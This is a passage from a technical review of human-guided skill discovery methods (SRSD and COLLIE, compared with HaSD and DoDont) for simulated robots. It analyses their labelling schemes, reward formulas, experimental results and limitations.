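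The method used far more comparisons than HaSD. For each kind of simulated person, Lin and Brown generated 5,000 sets of 16 comparisons, which makes 160,000 comparisons in environments with two kinds of person and 320,000 in those with four. At 12 seconds per comparison, people would need about 530 hours to label the smaller number and 1,070 hours to label the larger. The 320,000 comparisons would have to serve more than 114 tasks to use fewer labels per task than HaSD's 2,800. With fewer sets, the skills became less safe, while task performance fell only slightly.

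If a suitable collection of comparisons already exists, reusing it requires no extra labelling. Lin and Brown didn't have one and used a program to generate all their labels. The program answered each version's questions according to the theory of choice that version assumes. When they reversed some labels at random, safety declined more than task performance. Real answers may differ considerably from simulated ones. In a navigation test with another kind of label, Hussonnois and colleagues found that people disagreed with the simulated labeller 30% of the time.

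The learned skills reflect whatever preferences the crowd shares, whether or not they concern safety. If everyone dislikes crawling, none of the skills will include it, even if a new task requires the robot to pass under a low beam. If only some people recognise a danger, skills learned from everyone else's preferences may not avoid it. The high-level policy can't correct this, because it is trained only on the task reward and will use an unsafe skill if that skill earns more reward.

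## Labelling single behaviours instead of comparing pairs, 2026

Guidance that people prepare before training can fail on behaviour that nobody foresaw. For example, DoDont's classifier gave high scores to bad postures that didn't appear in any of its videos. Two methods from 2026 return to collecting human labels during training, but the labeller sees one segment at a time instead of a pair. In Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery (SRSD), the labeller names the behaviour, such as running or jumping. In COLLIE, the labeller rates it as good, neutral or bad.

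### SRSD: naming the behaviour

Hussonnois and colleagues designed SRSD for users who want several kinds of behaviour from one robot. They draw on cognitive psychology research that found people sort what they see into everyday categories without training and with little effort. Someone who watches football can tell running from kicking the ball, and knows that sleeping isn't part of the game.

Each query shows a segment of 25 time steps. The labeller marks it "irrelevant" if it contains no relevant behaviour, and otherwise picks the category that fits best. Hussonnois and colleagues' interface also lets the labeller add categories while working, up to a maximum set beforehand.

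A network $q(c|s,a)$ learns from these labels. It gives each step a score for every category $c$, and the scores add up over the segment $\sigma$:

$$p(c|\sigma) = \frac{\exp \sum_t q(c|s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{c'} \exp \sum_t q(c'|s_t,a_t)}$$

This resembles the Bradley–Terry formula, but it compares several categories' scores for one segment instead of comparing two segments on one score. If the sums are 2 for running, 1 for jumping and 0 for irrelevant behaviour, the predicted probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

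Every code $z$ also specifies one of the relevant categories. With the simulated robots, a code had 32 entries: 28 random numbers, and four entries that were all 0 except for a single 1 marking the category. At each step, the policy earns a relevance reward for behaving in a way that the network assigns to that category, $c_z$:

$$r^{\text{rel}} = \log \frac{\exp q(c_z|s,a)}{\sum_{c} \exp q(c|s,a)}$$

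Suppose the scores for a single step are 2, 1 and 0, as above. The step's reward is $\log 0.665$, or about −0.41, under a code for running, and $\log 0.245$, or about −1.41, under a code for jumping. SRSD reserves an equal share of the codes for each category, so a slight preference for running can't eliminate jumping, as it could in the original HaSD.

The relevance reward does nothing for variety within a category, so the full reward has two more terms:

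$$r^{\text{SRSD}} = r^{\text{exp}} + r^{\text{div}} + w\, r^{\text{rel}}$$

Both extra terms come from ComSD, a skill discovery method that Liu and others published in 2023. The diversity term $r^{\text{div}}$ is large when a movement matches its own code better than it matches other codes. The exploration term $r^{\text{exp}}$ is large in states far from other states the agent has visited. The weight $w$ is 0 until labelling begins and then equals the fraction of the feedback budget used so far, so early mistakes in the network do little harm.

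The relevance reward can impose a real penalty, which DoDont and FoG can't do. If the network gives the required category a probability of 1%, the penalty for that step is 4.6. A labeller could therefore discourage running through a hazard by labelling it irrelevant. But a motionless robot gets the same label, so the training data don't distinguish dangerous behaviour from useless behaviour. The labels also don't rank behaviour within a category. A limping run and a smooth one are both labelled "running", unless the labeller decides that the limp doesn't count as running.

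### Finding rare behaviour to label

Names are useful only if the labeller sees relevant behaviour, and random sampling produced very few relevant segments for some robots, only 2% for the one-legged hopper. SRSD instead uses its own network to choose which segments to show. It draws a large batch, sorts the segments by predicted category, discards those it predicts to be irrelevant and takes equal numbers from the remaining categories. With this selection, more than half of the labels went to relevant behaviour for each of the four robots, including 79% for the two-legged walker.

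The information in a category label depends heavily on which segments are selected. With four relevant categories and one irrelevant one, a label could carry at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. If 2% of segments are relevant and the four categories are equally common, a perfectly reliable label carries only 0.18 bits on average, because the answer is almost always "irrelevant". If half are relevant, it carries 2 bits. So for a robot like the hopper, selecting segments well increases the information per label about elevenfold. Without that selection, a category label could carry less information than a good comparison.

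The selection has the same weakness as S-EPOA's because it relies on the model it is supposed to correct. If the network mistakes all jumps for irrelevant behaviour, the program discards them and the labeller never gets to name one. Mixing a few random segments into each session would guard against this.

Hussonnois and colleagues also tried generating extra labels automatically, as SURF does, for both SRSD and HaSD, but this helped little. Practising the less-labelled categories more often also helped little, probably because the selection of segments had already balanced the labels.

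### SRSD against HaSD

The main tests used a cheetah, a hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, with four relevant categories each. A simulated labeller gave 1,400 labels. It had a hidden reward for each category and compared a segment's average reward with a threshold. For example, if running was the best-fitting category and the segment's average reward was 60% of the running threshold, the labeller answered "running" 60% of the time and "irrelevant" otherwise.

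Hussonnois and colleagues then tested the skills on tasks in three ways. They tried a random skill, tried several skills and kept the best, and trained the best skill for 96,000 more steps on the task's own reward. They measured the probability that a run of SRSD outscores a run of a rival method on a randomly chosen task, where 0.5 means no difference. SRSD was significantly better than LSD, ComSD and another method without human labels in all three tests.

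That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the four relevant categories were the test tasks, and the labeller's hidden rewards were the task rewards. SRSD therefore got information about the tasks from its 1,400 labels, which the methods without labels didn't have.

HaSD is a fairer baseline because it also received 1,400 labels and Hussonnois and colleagues had extended it to handle several categories. Before the further training, SRSD was ahead of HaSD on average, but not clearly. It was significantly better only afterwards. The tests before further training measure the learned skills most directly, so the robot results are modest evidence that naming behaviours works better than comparing pairs.

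The clearest difference appeared in Nav2D, where the wanted behaviour was travelling to 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 sectors of the room. Hussonnois and colleagues drew 1,000 skills from each policy and measured how many ended up in the wanted sectors and how much of those sectors they covered. SRSD's skills spread fairly evenly over all the sectors, while HaSD's left gaps when there were four or more wanted sectors.

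In this test each category was just a place, so the result doesn't show that SRSD could teach a robot 16 kinds of movement. No robot had to learn more than four. SRSD and HaSD also differ in more than the type of label. SRSD selects segments using a network that predicts categories, which HaSD doesn't have, and SRSD performed worse when Hussonnois and colleagues replaced this selection with random sampling. Some of its lead over HaSD may therefore come from selecting better segments to ask about.

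### How many names SRSD needs

Hussonnois and colleagues repeated the robot experiments with 400, 100 and 40 labels. Randomly chosen skills did worse with fewer labels, but even with 40 they outperformed ComSD's. In Nav2D, HaSD had done no better than LSD with 40 comparisons. The two results aren't directly comparable because the environments and measures differ, but 40 labels, ten per category, were evidently enough to guide the robots towards the test tasks.

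Performance fell only slightly when the simulated labeller gave wrong answers 10% of the time. When more than 50% of its answers were wrong, the skills were much worse before further training on each task, though that training still improved them.

Like HaSD's, SRSD's labelling ends early, which has the same drawback for behaviour that appears later. For the robots, the listed settings schedule ten sessions of 140 labels between steps 20,000 and 200,000 of a 2-million-step run. A run took about ten hours, so the labeller is finished after a little over an hour, plus the time spent answering.

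The authors tested real labels by labelling segments themselves in Nav2D with four sectors. They gave 400 labels in 12 sessions of about a minute and a half each, and the resulting skills looked much like those from simulated labels. They disagreed with the simulated labeller on 30% of segments, partly because they accepted paths that ended just outside a sector, while the simulated labeller rejected them.

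Giving 400 labels in 18 to 20 minutes works out to 2.7 to 3 seconds each. When the same researchers tested HaSD, also with still images of paths in Nav2D, they took 2.6 seconds per comparison, so labelling one path took them no less time than comparing two. Comparing still images doesn't require watching a second video, and choosing among five answers may take longer than choosing between two. Any time saved in this setting has to come from needing fewer labels.

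### COLLIE: spreading a few ratings over many states

COLLIE, which Luan and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, aims to need very few labels. A person rates segments of 20 time steps as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2), and every state in a segment inherits its rating, so 40 ratings give 800 rated states. A reward model or classifier trained on so few ratings could easily learn accidental features, so COLLIE instead estimates how desirable a new state is by looking up the closest rated ones.

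This requires a sensible measure of closeness. Two numerical descriptions of a robot can be almost identical although one robot is standing and the other has fallen. Luan and colleagues therefore measure distances in the space that METRA's function $\phi$ learns. For each rating $i$, let $d_i$ be the distance from $\phi(s)$ to the nearest state with that rating. The weight of state $s$ is then

$$w(s) = \frac{0 \cdot e^{-d_0} + 1 \cdot e^{-d_1} + 2 \cdot e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0} + e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2}}$$

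This is an average of the three ratings in which closer ones count for more. Suppose a state lies at a distance of 2 from the nearest bad state, 1 from the nearest neutral one and 0.5 from the nearest good one. The exponentials are 0.135, 0.368 and 0.607, which add up to 1.110, so

$$w = \frac{0.368 + 2 \times 0.607}{1.110} \approx 1.42$$

If the distances to the good and bad states are swapped, the weight falls to 0.58.

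Because the weight multiplies METRA's reward, a movement that would earn 0.8 under METRA earns 1.14 in the first state and 0.46 in the second. Like Kim and colleagues with DoDont, Luan and colleagues could have put the weight into the limit on $\phi$ instead. They decided against it because the weight changes after every labelling session, so $\phi$ would have to keep adjusting to a new limit.

The weight never reaches 0, and it changes gradually at the edge of a hazard. In a task with only bad and neutral ratings, $\phi$ moves by at most 1 per time step, so a state rated bad that is one step from a state rated neutral has $d_0 = 0$ and $d_1 \le 1$. It therefore keeps at least $e^{-1}/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 27%, of METRA's reward. A state rated bad that is deeper inside the hazard, at $d_1 = 3$, keeps about 5%.

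### Which segments to rate

A lookup only works if some rated state lies near every state that matters. COLLIE therefore asks about segments unlike those already rated. For each state, the program finds the five nearest rated states and computes

$$H(s) = \log\Big(1 + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \|s - s^{(j)}\|\Big)$$

where $s^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th nearest. A state that matches five rated ones scores 0, and a state at an average distance of 9 scores $\log 10$, or about 2.3. The score of a segment is the sum over its states. In each session, the program draws 50 random segments and shows the labeller the five with the highest scores. It doesn't recalculate the scores between choices, so all five could come from the same unfamiliar corner.

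This formula uses distances between raw states, which Luan and colleagues had rejected as a guide to desirability. They explain that when a robot's environment is complex, the learned space may not yet be good enough early in training.

For Ant and HalfCheetah, training lasted 10,000 rounds of eight episodes each. The first labelling session came after 2,000 rounds and the rest followed every 1,000 rounds, for a total of eight sessions and 40 labels. The last session came 90% of the way through training, so COLLIE can react to late behaviour far better than HaSD or SRSD. But a person has to be available for eight sessions spread over most of the run, each taking less than a minute.

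### Does closeness mean similar desirability?

COLLIE depends on the idea that states close together in the learned space deserve the same rating. Luan and colleagues call such a space semantically coherent. Most states have no rating, so they enforce this property indirectly, by keeping consecutive states within a distance of 1 of each other. They reason that consecutive states usually deserve the same rating, since a robot rarely goes from safe to unsafe in a single step. METRA already applies this constraint, so COLLIE's learned space is essentially METRA's.

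The limit guarantees less than the definition requires. It places states close together if the agent can get from one to the other in a few steps, but it doesn't ensure that states placed close together are only a few steps apart, or alike in any other way. For Ant, the learned space had two dimensions, which tend to represent the robot's location under METRA's reward. An upright Ant and an overturned one at the same location could therefore be placed at nearly the same point and so receive nearly the same weight.

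Nine of the ten tasks don't test for this, because their ratings depended on where the robot was. In the tenth, a cheetah had to travel without flipping. COLLIE scored 216 on a measure of safe travel, compared with 187 for METRA and 210 for a version of COLLIE with a hand-written weight. Ratings of posture can evidently work, although there was little room for improvement, since 89% of the places METRA's cheetah visited already counted as safe.

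Luan and colleagues support the lookup with a theorem. Let $P^*$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve, given that people don't always rate the same state the same way. With enough labels, the error rate of COLLIE's lookup is at most

$$2P^* - \tfrac{3}{2}(P^*)^2$$

If $P^*$ is 10%, the bound is 18.5%. This adapts a result about nearest-neighbour classifiers that Cover and Hart published in 1967.

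The theorem offers little assurance about COLLIE in practice. It assumes that the number of labels grows without limit and that the program draws the labelled states independently. COLLIE has only 40 labels, and it picks unusual segments, each containing 20 closely related states. The proof also assumes that, as labels accumulate, the nearest rated state becomes practically identical to the new one. If the learned space puts upright and overturned robots at the same point, more labels won't make that assumption true.

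Luan and colleagues also tested the learned space by replacing METRA's limit with the Euclidean distance between raw states. Safe travel fell by about half for both the cheetah and an Ant that had to stay in the north. But this change makes the underlying skill discovery method close to LSD, which did much worse than METRA on the cheetah task even without guidance, so the drop may be due more to poorer skills than to poorer weights.

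### What forty ratings achieved

Luan and colleagues measured safe coverage. They divided the floor into squares one unit wide, added a point for each safe square the skills visited and subtracted one for each unsafe square. In the Ant task North, everything outside a northern wedge counted as unsafe, and in the Ant task Range, everything outside a circle did. In Hole, the robot started among four large round hazards. The table gives averages over five runs.

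| Task | METRA, no guidance | Adapted DoDont | COLLIE | Hand-written weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, North | −1,426 | 1,307 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Ant, Range | −1,247 | −428 | 362 | 621 |
| Ant, Hole | 1,179 | 1,132 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
| HalfCheetah, right side only | −8 | 83 | 102 | 98 |
| Four-legged robot, North (images) | −201 | 115 | 128 | 113 |
| Humanoid, Hole (images) | 22 | 76 | 81 | 75 |

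In four of the six tasks, COLLIE's average was close to or above that of a hand-written weight. This is a strong result for so few labels, particularly with camera images.

COLLIE's advantage over DoDont is less certain. No videos existed beforehand in this setting, so Luan and colleagues had the program collect whole trajectories during training and update DoDont's classifier as they came in. The results are therefore little evidence of how DoDont would perform with good videos. Even without them, the adapted version came close to COLLIE on most tasks and was far behind only on Range.

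Luan and colleagues report using 100 labels for the two tasks with images, but their listed settings yield at most 20. Those settings call for five labels per session, with the first session after 2,000 rounds and another every 1,000 rounds until the run ends at 5,000. Either the experiments on those tasks followed a different schedule or they used fewer labels than reported.

Two of the Ant tasks also used "good" ratings, for safe places in the north. On these tasks too, COLLIE beat almost all the other methods, and its skills clustered in the preferred area. The other tasks needed only "bad" and "neutral", so the evidence is mainly about keeping a robot away from things.

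### Fewer than forty

Luan and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with 20 and 10 labels and concluded that COLLIE still follows human intent. The table adds METRA's results from the main experiments as the no-label case. The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations over five runs.

| Labels | Ant, North | Ant, Hole |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (METRA) | −1,426 ± 756 | 1,179 ± 147 |
| 10 | 801 ± 654 | 766 ± 220 |
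| 20 | 1,036 ± 592 | 830 ± 244 |
| 40 | 1,333 ± 129 | 1,149 ± 127 |

On North, ten labels greatly improved the average result, but results varied so much that some runs must have gone badly. A user who could do only one run could not count on a good result with fewer than 40 labels. On Hole, COLLIE with 10 or 20 labels had lower safe coverage than METRA with none.

How the program chose the segments mattered on some tasks and not on others.

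| Segments the labeller saw | Ant, Hole | Ant, North | Ant, Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from rated states (COLLIE) | 1,149 | 1,333 | 330 |
| Far from rated states, measured in the learned space | 951 | 1,285 | 344 |
| Random | 634 | 1,258 | 41 |
| Those with the least certain rating | 1,034 | 1,059 | −80 |

On North, random segments did almost as well as COLLIE's choice, probably because a single wedge is easy to learn. They did much worse on the other two tasks. Choosing the least certain segments, a common approach in learning from comparisons, was worse than random on both North and Range. It refines the boundary already learned from the ratings and neglects places nobody has rated. On Range, the version that used the learned space did slightly better than COLLIE's choice, although Luan and colleagues write that their choice beat all the alternatives on every task.

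One of the paper's own tests shows that small differences in these experiments deserve little weight. COLLIE phases in the guidance by mixing $w(s)$ with a constant weight of 1, which fades out over the first $1/k$ of training, where $k$ is an adjustable setting. With the chosen value of 5, the constant is gone after 2,000 of Ant's 10,000 rounds, exactly when the first labels arrive. If the listed settings are right, values of 5, 10 and infinity should all give the same results, because the constant is gone by the time there is any guidance to phase in. Yet the averages on North were 1,333, 1,252 and 1,121 respectively. Luan and colleagues attribute the difference to smoother guidance, but it may well be chance.

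In another experiment, adding $w(s)$ to METRA's reward instead of multiplying reduced safe coverage from 1,333 to 1,161 on North and from 1,149 to 354 on Hole. This doesn't test HaSD's approach, because $w(s)$ is never negative, so adding it can't penalise a hazard, and because its influence was fixed, whereas HaSD uses an adjustable $\alpha$.

### Fewer hazards, but less ground

On Hole, COLLIE's safe coverage was no higher than METRA's even with 40 labels, although 91% of the squares it visited were safe, compared with 75% for METRA. If a share $q$ of $N$ visited squares is safe, safe coverage is $N(2q-1)$. By this formula, METRA's skills visited an estimated 1,780 safe squares and 600 unsafe ones, while COLLIE's visited about 1,280 safe squares and 130 unsafe ones. COLLIE reduced the number of unsafe squares visited by more than three quarters, but it also reduced the number of safe ones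 by over a quarter. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad the hazards are. It is clearly an improvement for a robot that would break in a hole, but the two methods have similar safe coverage because that measure gives safe and unsafe squares equal weight.

Much of the missed area lies behind the holes, which the robot did not reach even with the hand-written weight. Luan and colleagues attribute this to METRA's reward. Once the robot has gone round a hole, it earns the most by continuing straight ahead and gains nothing by turning in behind the hole. Increasing the code from two dimensions to four made no difference. They suggest adding a bonus for rarely visited states, which SRSD's reward already includes.

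Counting squares can also hide how long a robot spends in danger. A skill that walks out of the safe area and stops there adds only one or two unsafe squares, however long it stays. Luan and colleagues also tested randomly chosen Ant skills on a task that rewarded movement and deducted 20 for each step in an unsafe area. On Range, COLLIE's skills averaged −913, not much better than METRA's −1,149 and about the same as LSD's −894. To score that low, a typical skill must have spent roughly a quarter or more of its 200 steps outside the circle, yet 81% of the squares that COLLIE's skills visited were safe. COLLIE did clearly better than METRA on North and Hole, averaging 1,054 and 651 compared with METRA's −1,897 and 224.

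This is less of a problem for a user who can try all the skills and keep the best. COLLIE's best skill on Range scored 674, close to the 718 reached with the hand-written weight.

The hardest test was a car among randomly placed hazards. Even with the hand-written weight, only 37% of the squares the car visited were safe. More labels would not fix this, since better ratings can only bring COLLIE closer to the hand-written weight. One possible reason is that COLLIE, like DoDont and FoG, has no penalty for driving through a narrow hazard.

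### Ratings from people

Luan and colleagues also collected human ratings on the Range task. The labellers saw the robot's path drawn on a map and gave 40 labels in each of five runs. Safe coverage averaged 361, compared with 362 for the simulated labeller, and varied less between runs.

This shows that people can supply usable ratings without being as consistent as a program. But these raters had received a description of the task, so they were applying someone else's rule to a drawing rather than expressing their own preferences. Judging whether a robot moves well would require video and leave more room for disagreement.

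In another test, the simulated labeller gave random answers near the edge of the safe area, where people would most likely be unsure. On Range this made no difference. On North, safe coverage fell from 1,333 to 1,084 when the uncertain band was at its widest. Errors far from the edge, such as a careless "neutral" for a robot deep inside a hole, could do more damage, because a lookup that uses only the nearest rated state can't use other labels to correct a wrong one.

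### Are ratings cheaper than comparisons?

People seem to rate videos faster than they compare them. In the user study in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 participants rated and compared videos of three simulated robots. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. For the cheetah robot, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the videos looked very similar.

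At those speeds, 40 ratings take just under three minutes and 40 comparisons about four and a half. For 1,400 labels, ratings take 100 minutes and comparisons 161. The difference is useful for SRSD but hardly matters for COLLIE, because almost all of COLLIE's saving comes from needing 40 labels where HaSD used thousands.

A rating can also carry more information than a comparison, up to 1.58 bits if its three answers are equally likely, but COLLIE's ratings seldom come close to that. In the tasks with only "bad" and "neutral", a rating carries at most one bit, the same limit as a comparison, and about 0.6 bits if 15% of segments are bad.

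People may also be less consistent when they rate. In experiments on a variety of tasks, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that single scores were often much noisier than single comparisons, and that comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their noise was low enough. People are probably more consistent with three broad ratings than with a scale of 1 to 100. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that a new way of learning from ratings can outperform comparison-based methods on several simulated locomotion tasks. But the feedback in those tests was simulated too, so they don't show how consistently people rate.

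No skill discovery experiment isolates the effect of replacing comparisons with ratings. Luan and colleagues did not run CDP or HaSD, and COLLIE differs from HaSD in almost every other respect. It builds on METRA instead of LSD, picks unfamiliar segments instead of random ones, multiplies rewards instead of adding them, and looks up ratings instead of training a reward model. Any of these differences could explain why COLLIE achieved so much more with 40 labels. A version of HaSD with METRA's learned space and better-chosen pairs might close much of the gap.

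Comparisons also have the advantage of ranking behaviours that would get the same label. A labeller can mark two gaits as acceptable in COLLIE, or as running in SRSD, but can't record which is better. A user who cares about that needs a finer scale, which makes labels less consistent, or has to go back to comparing.
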